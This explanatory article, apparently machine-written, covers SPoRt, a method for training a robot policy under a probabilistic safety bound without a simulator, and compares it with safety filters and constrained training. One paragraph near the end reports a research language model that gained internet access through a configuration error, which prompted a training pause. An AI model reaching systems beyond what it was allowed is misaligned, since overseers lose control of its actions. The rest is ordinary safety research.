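# Learned and deployed policies: training a task policy under a safety bound without a simulator

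## What are the learned policy and the deployed policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves at a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In the simplest setup, the agent acts with the same policy that the training algorithm adjusts. After the algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards, the agent acts with the new version.

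On a real machine that arrangement is risky, because an adjustment that raises the reward can also produce a policy that crashes. Engineers with a good simulator can let the crashes happen there. Without one, they can keep two policies. The training algorithm adjusts a *learned policy* for the task, but only a *deployed policy*, which is a corrected version of the learned one, controls the machine. *SPoRt* (short for Safe Policy Ratio; Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) presents a method based on this division, and the small robot in its experiments is simple enough to use for explaining all the terms.

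### A robot, a goal and a hazard

The robot is simulated in Safety Gymnasium, a software package for safe reinforcement learning experiments. It moves on a flat floor. The goal is a green circle, and the hazard is a red circle in the way. The simulation stands in for a real wheeled robot with a laser range sensor. The training method uses only data that such a robot could record, not the simulator's equations.

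A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment. Safety-Gymnasium's *Point* robot observes it through 44 sensor readings. Of these, 32 give the distances to goal and hazard in 16 directions around the robot, and the other 12 come from motion sensors and a magnetometer (seven of these are irrelevant on a flat floor with no magnetic field). An *action* is what the agent does next. For this robot, it is two numbers between −1 and 1 at each step, one for forward drive and one for turning. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. "Model-free" means that the agent does not know these probabilities and can only observe outcomes.

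An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the robot enters the goal or the hazard, or when it runs out of steps. The episode length, T, is the maximum number of steps, here 21. Cloete and colleagues started with a limit of 100 steps and cut it after seeing that the robot eventually needed about 14 on average. They did this because their bound on violations loosens with every additional step. For the same reason, they made the robot choose actions ten times less often than the package's default.

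The policies in this example are *stochastic*, meaning that in each state the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, written π(a|s). A neural network takes the 44 numbers as input and outputs the mean and standard deviation of two bell curves, one for drive and one for turning. The randomness lets the robot try different actions. SPoRt also relies on it, because it compares two policies by how much more likely one is than the other to choose a given action. If the base policy always chose the same action in a given state, the deployed policy could not differ from it.

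### What the robot must do, and what earns it reward

The safety requirement is that the robot reaches the goal within T steps and does not touch the hazard on the way. Cloete and colleagues write it in Linear Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

φ = (¬h U g) ∧ F≤T g

Here g stands for entering the goal and h for entering the hazard. The first half means "no hazard until goal" and the second means "goal at some point within T steps". The requirement is a yes-or-no property of a whole episode. A robot that avoids the hazard but doesn't reach the goal until step 21 violates it, and so does a robot that drives into the hazard. The *violation probability*, ε, is the chance that one episode breaks the requirement, which in this example includes both late arrivals and collisions.

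Other researchers often use a constrained Markov decision process, which caps the expected total cost of violations. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that such a cap still permits rare catastrophes, and require the probability of failure to be zero. SPoRt allows some risk, but expresses it as a probability per episode.

The *task reward* measures something else, namely how well the robot does the job. Cloete and colleagues wanted the robot to arrive sooner, and used the standard reward that Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page defines:

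r = c × (D_last − D_now), plus a bonus on arrival

D is the distance to the goal before and after the step, and c is a constant. The formula has no term for the hazard, but contact with the hazard ends the episode during training, so the robot loses any reward it would still have received.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Without the discount, the distance rewards would add up to c times the total distance closed, and a slow success would have the same return as a quick one. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the robot experiment, the arrival bonus is worth about 2 per cent more if the robot arrives two steps sooner.

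An engineer could instead penalize safety violations in the reward. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAITH*, a method tested on a humanoid robot, that a small penalty can permit violations and a large one can make the policy overly conservative. The size of a penalty also doesn't translate directly into a probability of violation. Keeping the safety requirement separate from the reward lets the engineer fix the requirement while the algorithm optimizes the reward. In their talk on SPoRt, Cloete and colleagues say the method is better suited to improving an existing skill than to teaching the agent a new one.

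Two further quantities tell the algorithm which actions to favour. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give the usual definitions. The *value function* v(s) is the return to expect from state s onwards under a given policy. The action value q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference:

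A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

Suppose the robot's expected return from its current state is 2.0. If turning more sharply now and then driving as usual would give an average return of 2.1, the sharper turn has an advantage of 0.1, and training should make the robot more likely to choose it.

An advantage is always defined relative to a policy. The same sharp turn may increase reward for a robot that steers well afterwards and reduce it for one that tends to drift into the hazard. When one policy acts and another learns, it matters which policy's advantage the data measure.

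### Three policies and one step of training

The *base policy*, π_base, is a policy that engineers have already tested, and SPoRt starts from it. For the robot, Cloete and colleagues trained one with a sparse reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for entering the hazard and 0 otherwise. The policy violated the requirement several times during training, but they think this doesn't affect their results because only the finished policy matters. For real hardware, they suggest that one could train with a safety harness, or in a simulator where crashes do no harm, and then validate the policy in the real environment. They ran the finished policy for about 10,000 episodes and derived an upper bound of 0.9 per cent on its violation probability. Such a bound, which holds with a stated confidence 1 − β, is called a *certificate*.

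The learned policy, π_task, starts as a copy of the base policy. Training then changes its parameters to raise the task reward, and nothing forces it to stay safe.

The computer calculates the deployed policy, π_proj, from the learned policy and the base policy at every step, so π_proj has no network of its own. It is the distribution closest to the learned policy's that makes no action more than α times as likely as the base policy does, where α is the *ratio limit*. Replacing a policy or an action with the closest one that satisfies a constraint is called *projection*.

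Suppose that at one step of the loop the robot is rounding the hazard clockwise, with the hazard on its right, and consider only how it turns (negative numbers mean a turn to the right). For this state, the base policy gives a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The learned policy, which now takes a tighter curve, gives −0.6 and 0.4. With a ratio limit of 1.25, SPoRt's formula gives the permitted distribution closest to the learned policy's, which has a mean of about −0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. The deployed policy uses this distribution, so its mean is only about a quarter of the way from the base policy's to the learned policy's.

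The robot draws its turning action from this corrected distribution and executes it. The environment returns the next state and the reward. The computer stores all of these, along with the probability density that the deployed policy gave to the action, which the later update requires. After a batch of steps (128 in the robot experiment), the algorithm adjusts the learned policy, and the next batch begins.

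The robot never draws an action from π_task during training. After training, the engineers still run π_proj, computed from the final π_task in the same way.

### Correcting a distribution and correcting an action

SPoRt corrects the action distribution before the agent draws an action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a simpler example of this, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to one. ProSh, a method by Belardinelli and co-authors, also reshapes the distribution, using a learned estimate of future cost.

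A *safety filter* checks the single action that the learned policy has drawn, called the *proposed action*. If the filter classifies that action as unsafe, it substitutes another, called the *executed action*. Markgraf and colleagues study filters that choose the closest safe action. The filter in FAITH is a neural network trained to change the proposed action as little as possible while meeting a learned safety condition.

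The two approaches need different knowledge. A filter has to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues assume a perfect filter, which intervenes exactly when an action would take the system out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. This assumption lets them guarantee that there are no failures. Cloete and colleagues chose not to use filters because they generally need a model of the environment to predict danger. FAITH shows that a filter can work without a model, but Zhang and colleagues state that their learned safety estimate is not a formal certificate.

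SPoRt's correction compares the learned policy's action probabilities with those of the base policy. It doesn't assess whether an action is dangerous, and nothing checks an action once the robot has drawn it. If the base policy would occasionally drive into the hazard, the deployed policy may too, but the engineer has a limit on how often.

The stored data also differ. After SPoRt's correction, the executed action is drawn from a known bell curve. A filter can turn many proposed actions into the same executed action. For example, if the sharpest safe turn is −0.4, proposals of −0.6 and −0.9 may both become −0.4, with the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It makes it impossible to tell from the data which of the two proposals was better.

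A learned policy combined with a filter still yields a deployed policy. Oh and colleagues define the deployed policy's probability of executing an action from a given set as the probability that the learned policy proposes an action that the filter maps into that set. The term "deployed policy" therefore applies to both approaches, while "proposed action" makes sense only with a filter.

### The same pair under other names

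The two policies have no standard names. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them the "raw actor policy" and the "filtered closed-loop policy". The general survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "target policy" for the policy the algorithm is learning and "behavior policy" for the policy that collects the data.

| Work | Learned policy | Deployed policy | What the correction changes |
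|---|---|---|---|
| Cloete and colleagues | task policy, π_task | projected policy, π_proj | the distribution |
| Langlois and Everitt | virtual policy | empirical policy | either |
| Oh and colleagues | task policy | filtered or executed policy | a single action |
| Zhang and colleagues | task policy, proposing a "nominal action" | task policy and filter together | a single action |
| Markgraf and colleagues | unsafe policy | safe or safeguarded policy | a single action |
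| *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* | raw actor policy | filtered closed-loop policy | a single action |
| *Reinforcement Learning* | target policy | behavior policy | no correction implied |

The last row is the loosest match. A behaviour policy is any policy that supplied data, whether or not it is safe. Engineers normally intend to run the target policy eventually, but in SPoRt they never do.

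SPoRt's notation can also mislead. Cloete and colleagues first state their bound, ε_task, for a policy π_task that respects the ratio limit. A few paragraphs later, π_task is the unconstrained network, which need not respect the limit. The bound is still called ε_task, but it now applies to π_proj, the deployed policy.

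## Why can the policy being trained not simply be run?

SPoRt's training algorithm is a policy-gradient method, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The agent has to try an action before the algorithm can learn much about it, so training always includes actions with unknown results. Cloete and colleagues point out that the standard methods let the agent explore any behaviour, including behaviour an engineer would call unsafe.

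Without a simulator, every trial happens on the real machine, and after each update the trials run a new policy that nobody has tested.

### Why the old test no longer applies

The base policy's certificate assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the test episodes. An update changes how the robot acts and therefore which states it reaches, so the assumption no longer holds and the old test can't show whether the new policy is safe.

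If the base policy keeps the robot on the flat floor far from the hazard, few test episodes include states right beside the hazard. If an update then makes the robot cut the corner more closely, its safety depends on how it steers in those states.

The task reward also tends to push the robot towards the hazard, which lies on the way to the goal. Cloete and colleagues trained one policy on the task reward alone, in a version of the environment where touching the hazard didn't end the episode. The robot learned to drive straight at the goal without avoiding anything.

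Training can change the risk a lot even if each update changes it only a little. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the widely used algorithm that SPoRt adapts, discourages large changes in a single update, but it compares each new policy with the one just before it, so two hundred small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. SPoRt's ratio limit always compares the deployed policy with the base policy, so the engineer can keep using the base policy's test.

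### What it would cost to test every version

The engineer could also test each new version before relying on it, but the testing would take far more episodes than the training. In the robot experiment, training takes 30,000 steps and the algorithm updates the policy every 128 steps, or about nine episodes, so there are about 234 updates. Repeating the base policy's 10,000-episode test for every version would take about 2.3 million episodes, while the whole training run takes roughly 2,200, since an episode lasts about 14 steps at first and slightly fewer later on.

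Smaller tests are possible. If no test episode fails, the formula that Cloete and colleagues use gives a bound of 0.9 per cent after about 1,800 episodes at their very high confidence level (β = 10⁻⁷), or after about 330 episodes at 95 per cent confidence. The table gives the totals and converts them to time, assuming that one real attempt takes 30 seconds including the reset.

| What the robot runs | Episodes | Time at 30 seconds each |
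|---|---|---|
| The training run itself | 2,200 | 18 hours |
| One test of the base policy | 10,000 | 3.5 days |
| 234 tests of 10,000 episodes | 2.3 million | 2.2 years |
| 234 tests of 1,800 episodes, none failing | 420,000 | 5 months |
| 234 tests of 330 episodes, none failing, 95 per cent confidence | 78,000 | 4 weeks |

Even the option that needs the fewest episodes takes 35 times as many as the training run. At 95 per cent confidence, up to a dozen of the 234 certificates could also be wrong. A policy passes the small tests only if no episode fails. A bound of 0.9 per cent from 10,000 episodes implies about 45 failures. A policy with that failure rate would almost never complete 1,800 episodes without a failure, so the base policy itself would not pass.

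A more basic problem is that testing a policy means running it. If an update has raised the violation probability to 20 per cent, the engineer finds out from failures on the real machine. She can stop the test after the first few, but by then the robot may already have hit something.

### When a simulator exists

With an adequate simulator, engineers can train the learned policy there without a safety limit and correct it only when it first runs in the real world. Cloete and colleagues also tried this, using tests to represent a first run on a real robot. They took the policy that drove straight at the goal, which they had trained separately for 100,000 steps, and ran only its projection. With this method, engineers still need a certified base policy, because the projection keeps the deployed policy close to that policy, but they don't have to collect training data under the safety limit.

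Without a simulator, the correction applies from the first step of training. Before training starts, the engineers therefore have to choose the highest violation probability they will accept and calculate the ratio limit from it.

Nearly all researchers who work on walking robots use simulators. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) says that training usually requires tens of millions of interactions, which would take months of continuous operation on a physical robot and wear it out. SPoRt's 30,000 steps are few enough for a real machine, but only because the policy can already do the task when training starts.

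A simulator can also be too inaccurate to help. In early experiments for *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a four-legged research robot, policies exploited simulator errors and learned behaviour that didn't transfer to the real robot. Some tasks are hard to simulate. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot arm to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. The motion depends on a flexible whip moving through air at high speed and on the contact between the blocks, and they call the dynamics intractably complex.

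Many projects combine simulation with learning on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 100 real-world training runs on three kinds of robot, in which policies trained in simulation continued learning on the hardware. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), on robot hands, argues that an accurate simulator reduces the work on the real robot, but that a new hand or task still requires some adaptation there.

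### Constrained training

Researchers have other ways to make learning safer, and the best known is the constrained Markov decision process, with its cap on expected cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the cap as follows, for a cost c at each step and a budget d:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Cloete and colleagues object that many applications need a limit on the probability that an episode goes wrong, rather than on the expected cost. If each step inside the hazard has a cost of 1 and the discount is ignored, a policy that spends ten steps there in 1 per cent of episodes has the same expected cost, 0.1, as a policy that spends one step there in 10 per cent of episodes. Yet the second policy breaks the safety requirement ten times as often.

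The engineer can avoid this problem by giving a violation a one-time cost of 1 and ending the episode when it occurs. Without a discount, the expected cost is exactly the violation probability. With γ = 0.99 and at most 21 steps, a violation still costs at least 0.81 after discounting, so a budget of 0.008 keeps the violation probability below 1 per cent. For short episodes, then, the objection applies to the usual choice of costs rather than to the framework itself.

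Staying within the budget is harder while the agent is still learning. Wendl and colleagues write that methods that scale to complex tasks typically fail to stay within it during training. They prove that their own method, SOOPER, keeps to the budget in every training episode with high probability. SOOPER's agent follows the learned policy as long as the cost so far, plus a cautious estimate of the cost to come, stays below the budget. Otherwise, a conservative policy takes over.

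The cautious estimate comes from a model of the environment, which the agent learns from its own data. The proof assumes that the model's error margins are reliable and that the engineer knows a limit on how abruptly the environment's response can change. Engineers who can justify these assumptions have an alternative to SPoRt, which does not use such a model.

### Filters and recorded data

Most safety filters need a model too, but engineers can sometimes learn one from data gathered with a safe controller. Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, did so for a hydraulic cylinder, which is strong enough to do serious damage. They ran a stable controller on random reference signals and trained a neural network to predict the cylinder's response. The network's prediction errors were more than a hundred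 times smaller than those of the standard equations.

Maitan and colleagues then used the network as a simulator for a first round of training and to build a filter for a second round on the real test bench. The agent trained on the hardware generally tracked the desired force better than the one trained only in simulation. The filter reduced instability, though they describe the stability it enforces as approximate and say extreme operating conditions remain a challenge.

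A model can also be useful for safety when it is too crude for training. *Real-DRL* (Mao, 2025) backs up the learning agent with a physics-based controller that handles only safety-critical functions, on systems including a real four-legged robot. So the lack of an adequate simulator doesn't rule out every filter, but the guarantee can only be as good as the model. SPoRt's bound, in contrast, would hold however poorly the environment was understood, as long as the environment stays the same.

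An engineer could also avoid trials by training only on recorded data, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. SPoRt's own procedure would supply about 140,000 steps of such data, from the 10,000 episodes used to certify the base policy. That is more than four times as many steps as the training run collects, and using them puts nobody at further risk.

The recordings contain few examples of whatever the new policy would do differently, and the algorithm can't check its estimates by trying those actions. Wendl and colleagues describe a common remedy, penalising the agent for going outside the data. The finished policy is still untested when it starts its first real episode. The engineer could apply SPoRt's projection at that point, just as for a policy from a simulator. She would then lose whatever the robot could have learned by acting, which may or may not matter much for a policy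 that has to stay close to the base policy anyway.

### Robots that do learn on the real machine

Some researchers do run the policy they are training. Luo and colleagues did this with robot arms that learned to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt. In their system, HIL-SERL, a human operator watches the robot and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The operator's action then replaces the policy's, and the algorithm learns from both. For tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller also limits the commands that reach the arm.

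Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, but the timing belt took six. The final policies succeeded in every reported test. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged a 49.7 per cent success rate, which suggests that the robot learned a great deal from its own trials. Jenga was the only task without live corrections. Luo and colleagues thought they would be impractical there, so they gave the robot 30 demonstrations beforehand.

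Whether the policy being trained can simply be run therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A robot arm that misses the slot when inserting a memory card can try again. Luo and colleagues' precautions make mistakes less frequent and less harmful, but they don't provide a figure for how often mistakes will happen, and this task doesn't need one. A human operator isn't a dependable substitute for such a figure either. *GAINS* (2026) notes that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy. Automating them may help. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic interventions replaced the human ones, and training took no longer than with HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

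Other projects are closer to SPoRt because the policy being trained never acts alone. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a learned correction and a fixed policy that imitates human demonstrations together determine what the robot hand does.

Even minor mistakes add up. The Open Ant gradually wore holes in its feet while learning and sometimes got tangled in its cable. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* explains that each exploratory mistake with a robot hand uses up robot time and requires someone to reset the scene.

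Cases that combine real hardware, serious danger and a mathematical safety condition are much rarer. Maitan and colleagues say that safe reinforcement learning on real robots "remain[s] scarce". Researchers often test methods meant for physical robots only in simulation, as with *SafeExplorer* (2026), which aims to reduce falls during training. Cloete and colleagues have also tested SPoRt only in simulation, so they have not yet shown that it works for training on real systems, although such training does exist.

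Developers of language-model agents face a related problem when an agent in training can reach live systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

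### Where the base policy comes from

SPoRt starts from a policy that is already competent and fairly safe, which has to be trained first. Cloete and colleagues trained theirs in the simulated environment they used for everything else. This training took 100,000 steps, more than three times as many as the later training for speed, and went through five stages of increasing difficulty. The safety violations harmed nothing because they happened in simulation. Training this initial policy on a real robot without a simulator would run into the same problem that SPoRt is meant to solve.

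A base policy can come from several sources. A simulator that is too inaccurate for the final training may be good enough to produce one, since the certificate comes from tests in the real environment. Engineers may also have a conventional controller that has worked for years, although SPoRt would require them to add some randomness to its actions and certify the result. A policy can also be trained to imitate human demonstrations. Wendl and colleagues obtain their conservative policies from recorded data or simulators.

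A base policy that fails more often leaves SPoRt less room for improvement, because the engineer has to set a lower ratio limit to stay under the same violation probability.

The base policy also has to pass a first test, which means running it untested in the real world. In the robot experiment, that test would have included about 45 failed episodes, counting both collisions and late arrivals. An engineer who can't accept that many failures needs good reasons to trust the base policy before the test begins. With SPoRt, she has to take this risk once instead of 234 times.

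## How is the deployed policy built and bounded?

Before training, the engineer tests the base policy, turns the result into a certificate, and calculates how far the deployed policy may depart from the base policy. The computer then enforces this limit at every step.

### Certifying the base policy

The engineer runs the base policy for N episodes and counts the failures. Suppose she sees none. If each episode had a probability ε of breaking the safety requirement, the chance of N successes in a row would be (1 − ε)^N, and with a higher violation probability it would be smaller still. She chooses a small number β and solves this equation for ε:

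β = (1 − ε)^N

If the true violation probability were above ε, the chance of a test without failures would be less than β. A test without failures therefore gives confidence 1 − β that the violation probability is at most ε. For N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁷, ε is 0.0016.

The robot's certificate of 0.9 per cent is higher because some of its test episodes failed. For k failures, Cloete and colleagues use the binomial version of the formula:

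β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N episodes fail, so the sum is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures. With k = 0, the sum reduces to the simpler formula. The table gives the resulting bounds for a test of 10,000 episodes.

| Failures | Observed failure rate | Bound at β = 10⁻⁷ | Bound at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
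| 0 | 0 | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.17% |
| 45 | 0.45% | 0.90% | 0.58% |

The last row matches the robot experiment. The certificate is twice the observed failure rate, and most of that margin comes from the very high confidence level.

High confidence requires relatively few extra episodes. In a test without failures, lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻⁷ makes a wrong certificate 500,000 times less likely and takes only about 5.4 times as many episodes. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many episodes.

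Cloete and colleagues derive both formulas from the *scenario approach*, a theory of optimization under random constraints. A designer draws N random samples, finds the best solution that satisfies the constraints from all of them, and bounds the probability that this solution will violate the constraints from a new sample. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) gives the general theorem. For a problem with d decision variables, β is the same binomial sum, taken from i = 0 to d − 1.

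To apply the theorem, Cloete and colleagues give each episode a score that is negative if the episode broke the requirement. For the robot, the score depends on the distances to the goal and the hazard. They then look for the largest number that does not exceed any score in the test. This problem has one variable, so only the term (1 − ε)^N remains. In practice they need only the sign of each score, which shows whether the episode broke the requirement.

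*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) states that the bound holds for any probability distribution, and that for some problems it holds with equality. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know how the robot's starting positions vary or how noisy its sensors are, but the test episodes must be independent of each other and come from the same conditions as later use.

Engineers who look up the scenario approach may find a simpler rule for the number of samples. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives it as:

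N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

For a bound of 0.9 per cent at β = 10⁻⁷, this rule requires about 3,800 episodes without a failure, while the exact formula requires about 1,800. The exact formula takes slightly more effort to use, but this is worthwhile when the episodes run on real hardware.

### Carrying the certificate over to another policy

The certificate applies only to the policy that produced the test episodes. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) has the same restriction in problems where a decision changes the data distribution. Its guarantee applies to one fixed decision and requires all samples to come from the distribution that decision produces.

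SPoRt gets around the restriction by enforcing the ratio limit, α:

π_proj(a|s) ≤ α π_base(a|s) for every action a and state s

Now consider one particular episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and actions a₀, a₁, …, a_(T−1). Under the base policy, its probability is a product:

p₀(s₀) × π_base(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|a₀, s₀) × π_base(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|a₁, s₁) × …

Here p₀ is the probability of the starting state, and p is the probability that the environment moves to a given next state. For the deployed policy, π_proj replaces π_base and everything else stays the same. If we divide the deployed policy's product by the base policy's, p₀ and every p cancel. This leaves a product of T ratios of action probabilities, each at most α, so the deployed policy is at most α^T times as likely as the base policy to produce this episode.

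This applies to every episode, including every episode that breaks the safety requirement. Adding up the probabilities of all the violating episodes gives:

P_proj(violation) ≤ α^T × P_base(violation) ≤ α^T × ε_base

The robot's states and actions are continuous, so strictly these are densities and the sum is an integral, but the argument is the same. The resulting bound, which Cloete and colleagues call ε_task, is ε_base α^T.

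With α = 1.12, for example, the deployed policy is at most 4.9 times as likely as the base policy to produce a given 14-step collision. For an episode that uses all 21 steps, the factor is at most 10.8.

The engineer doesn't need to know how the environment responds to actions, because the environment's probabilities cancel. She also doesn't need to know where the hazard is. Its position determines which episodes count as violations, but the factor α^T is the same for all of them. ε_base already accounts for the hazard, because the base policy encountered it during the test.

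The inequality is also proved mathematically rather than estimated statistically, so it adds no further chance of error. If the base policy's certificate is correct, the bound holds for every policy within the ratio limit. One test can therefore replace the 234 tests in the previous section, although the violation probability still applies to each episode the robot runs.

Cloete and colleagues' own proof is longer because it covers more. They track the probability that the robot passes through a given sequence of regions, one per time step, and show that each step multiplies this probability by at most α. They then split the violations into mutually exclusive sequences. For collisions, these are all the sequences inside the hazard at one or more steps.

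Their version also allows the environment itself to change, provided that the engineer can limit the change. Suppose the robot gets new tyres and no next state becomes more than 1.05 times as likely as before. Over 21 steps, this multiplies the bound by a further 2.8. To rely on that figure, she would need to know something about the environment after all. The condition is also demanding. If an action always led to the same next state before the change and leads to a slightly different one afterwards, the ratio of the new probability to the old is infinite and there is no bound.

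SPoRt was not the first method to limit a ratio between policies. Taylor introduced quantilization in 2015 for agents whose stated goal may omit something important. The agent takes a reference distribution over actions, such as the choices humans make, and picks at random from the part that scores best on the stated goal, such as the top 10 per cent. With a 10 per cent cutoff, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference distribution, so the expected value of any unknown cost rises at most tenfold. SPoRt's bound for a single-step episode works the same way, with the violation as the unknown cost. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes quantilization and extends it to sequences of decisions in environments with a finite number of states.

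### Choosing the ratio limit

Let ε_max be the highest violation probability that the engineer will accept. Setting ε_base α^T equal to ε_max and solving for α gives:

α = (ε_max / ε_base)^(1/T)

In their talk, Cloete and colleagues give an example with ε_base = 0.00017, ε_max = 0.01 and T = 10. The acceptable probability, ε_max, is about 59 times the certified one, ε_base. The tenth root of 59 is about 1.5, so the deployed policy may make any action up to 50 per cent more likely than the base policy does.

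The example assumes an unusually good certificate. Establishing a bound of 0.00017 at β = 10⁻⁷ would take about 95,000 episodes without a failure, or about a month of continuous testing at 30 seconds per episode.

For the simulated robot, ε_base is 0.009 and T is 21. If the engineer accepts a violation probability of 10 per cent, the ratio of that probability to ε_base is about 11, and its 21st root is 1.12. Cloete and colleagues call 10 per cent "a fairly sensible (if high) value". The table shows the results for other values.

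| Certified bound, ε_base | Accepted probability, ε_max | Episode length, T | Ratio limit, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017% | 1% | 10 | 1.50 |
| 0.9% | 10% | 21 | 1.12 |
| 0.9% | 2% | 21 | 1.04 |
| 0.16% | 10% | 21 | 1.22 |
| 0.9% | 10% | 10 | 1.27 |
| 0.9% | 10% | 100 | 1.02 |

The fourth row assumes that the robot had passed all 10,000 test episodes. Its certified bound would then be almost six times lower, but the ratio limit would rise only from 1.12 to 1.22, because the formula takes a T-th root, which shrinks the effect of any improvement in the certificate. Cutting the episode to 10 steps would raise the limit more, to 1.27, if the base policy's bound stayed the same.

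### Projecting the learned policy

In their talk, Cloete and colleagues illustrate the ratio limit by drawing the base policy's bell curve for the current state and multiplying its height by α. The deployed policy's curve must stay below this scaled curve for every action.

A bell curve wider than the base policy's always exceeds the ceiling somewhere, because the base curve falls towards zero faster far from the centre. A curve of equal width with a different mean also exceeds it. The deployed policy's standard deviation must therefore be smaller than the base policy's, so the deployed policy explores less.

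When it is smaller, the ratio between the two curves has a highest point, which one can find by setting the derivative to zero. Write m for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. With a single action dimension, the maximum ratio is:

(σ_base / σ_proj) × exp[ (m_proj − m_base)² / (2(σ_base² − σ_proj²)) ]

The factor before the exponential accounts for making the curve narrower, which raises its peak. The exponential accounts for moving the mean. With several action dimensions, such as drive and turning, the maximum ratio is the product of these expressions, one for each dimension. This assumes a policy that draws the value for each dimension independently, which Cloete and colleagues call a diagonal Gaussian policy.

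In the example from the first section, the base policy had a mean turn of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the deployed policy had about −0.30 and 0.44. The action whose probability increases most is a turn of about −0.7, well beyond the new mean. The deployed policy makes it 1.25 times as likely as the base policy does, exactly the limit in that example.

Many policies satisfy the limit. SPoRt picks the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the learned policy. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, but it isn't symmetric, so the direction matters. SPoRt minimizes KL(π_proj ‖ π_task), which is the average of ln(π_proj/π_task) over actions drawn from the deployed policy. For one dimension this is:

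ln(σ_task / σ_proj) + [σ_proj² + (m_proj − m_task)²] / (2σ_task²) − ½

With several dimensions, the divergence is the sum of these expressions. In this direction, it is large if the deployed policy often takes actions that the learned policy would almost never take, and it increases less if the deployed policy misses some of the actions that the learned policy would take. When the learned policy has little spread in its actions, σ_task is small and the term in square brackets dominates. Minimizing that term gives the permitted distribution whose actions are closest, in mean square, to the learned policy's mean. If the learned policy already satisfies the limit, the projection leaves it unchanged.

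The problem is convex, so a standard solver can reliably find the best solution. Cloete and colleagues use CVXPY, an open-source package for convex optimization. They timed it on 1,000 randomly generated pairs of policies for each number of action dimensions. The solving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions but stayed on the order of milliseconds on a desktop computer. To reach this speed, they had to write the problem so that CVXPY could reuse its preparation from one step to the next, which made it about ten times faster.

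If the solver fails at some step, the robot can use the base policy for that step. The base policy's ratio to itself is 1, so this never breaks the limit. A solver failure reduces the robot's performance somewhat but doesn't affect the safety bound.

### How far the deployed policy can move

A small ratio limit gives little freedom. For a single action dimension and a base policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula for the maximum ratio determines the largest shift of the mean that any permitted bell curve can have at each α. The last column gives the bound on the violation probability for the robot's values, ε_base = 0.9 per cent and T = 21.

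| Ratio limit, α | Largest shift of the mean | Standard deviation at that shift | Bound on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.83 | none |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.57 | none |

For α = 1.12, the narrower curve contributes a factor of about 1.057 to the maximum ratio and the shifted mean a factor of about 1.059, which multiply to give 1.12. At α = 5, the mean can move by more than one standard deviation, but the bound ε_base α^T is then far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. It would stay below 10 per cent only in an episode with a single step.

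All these shifts scale with the base policy's standard deviation. On a scale from −1 to 1, a limit of 1.12 lets the mean turning command move by about 0.055 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.011 if it is 0.1. A more exploratory base policy therefore leaves more room for improvement at the same ratio limit. When the base curve is low and wide, its height changes slowly from one action to the next, so the curve can shift further before it exceeds the ceiling.

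Cloete and colleagues accounted for this by setting a target for the base policy's randomness during training (a differential entropy of 0 per action). A single bell curve meets this target when its standard deviation is about 0.24. If the trained policy was close to that, a ratio limit of 1.12 allowed the mean turning command to move by less than 0.03. But an engineer can't make the base policy as random as possible, because beyond some point it will miss the goal or hit the hazard more often, which lowers the ratio limit.

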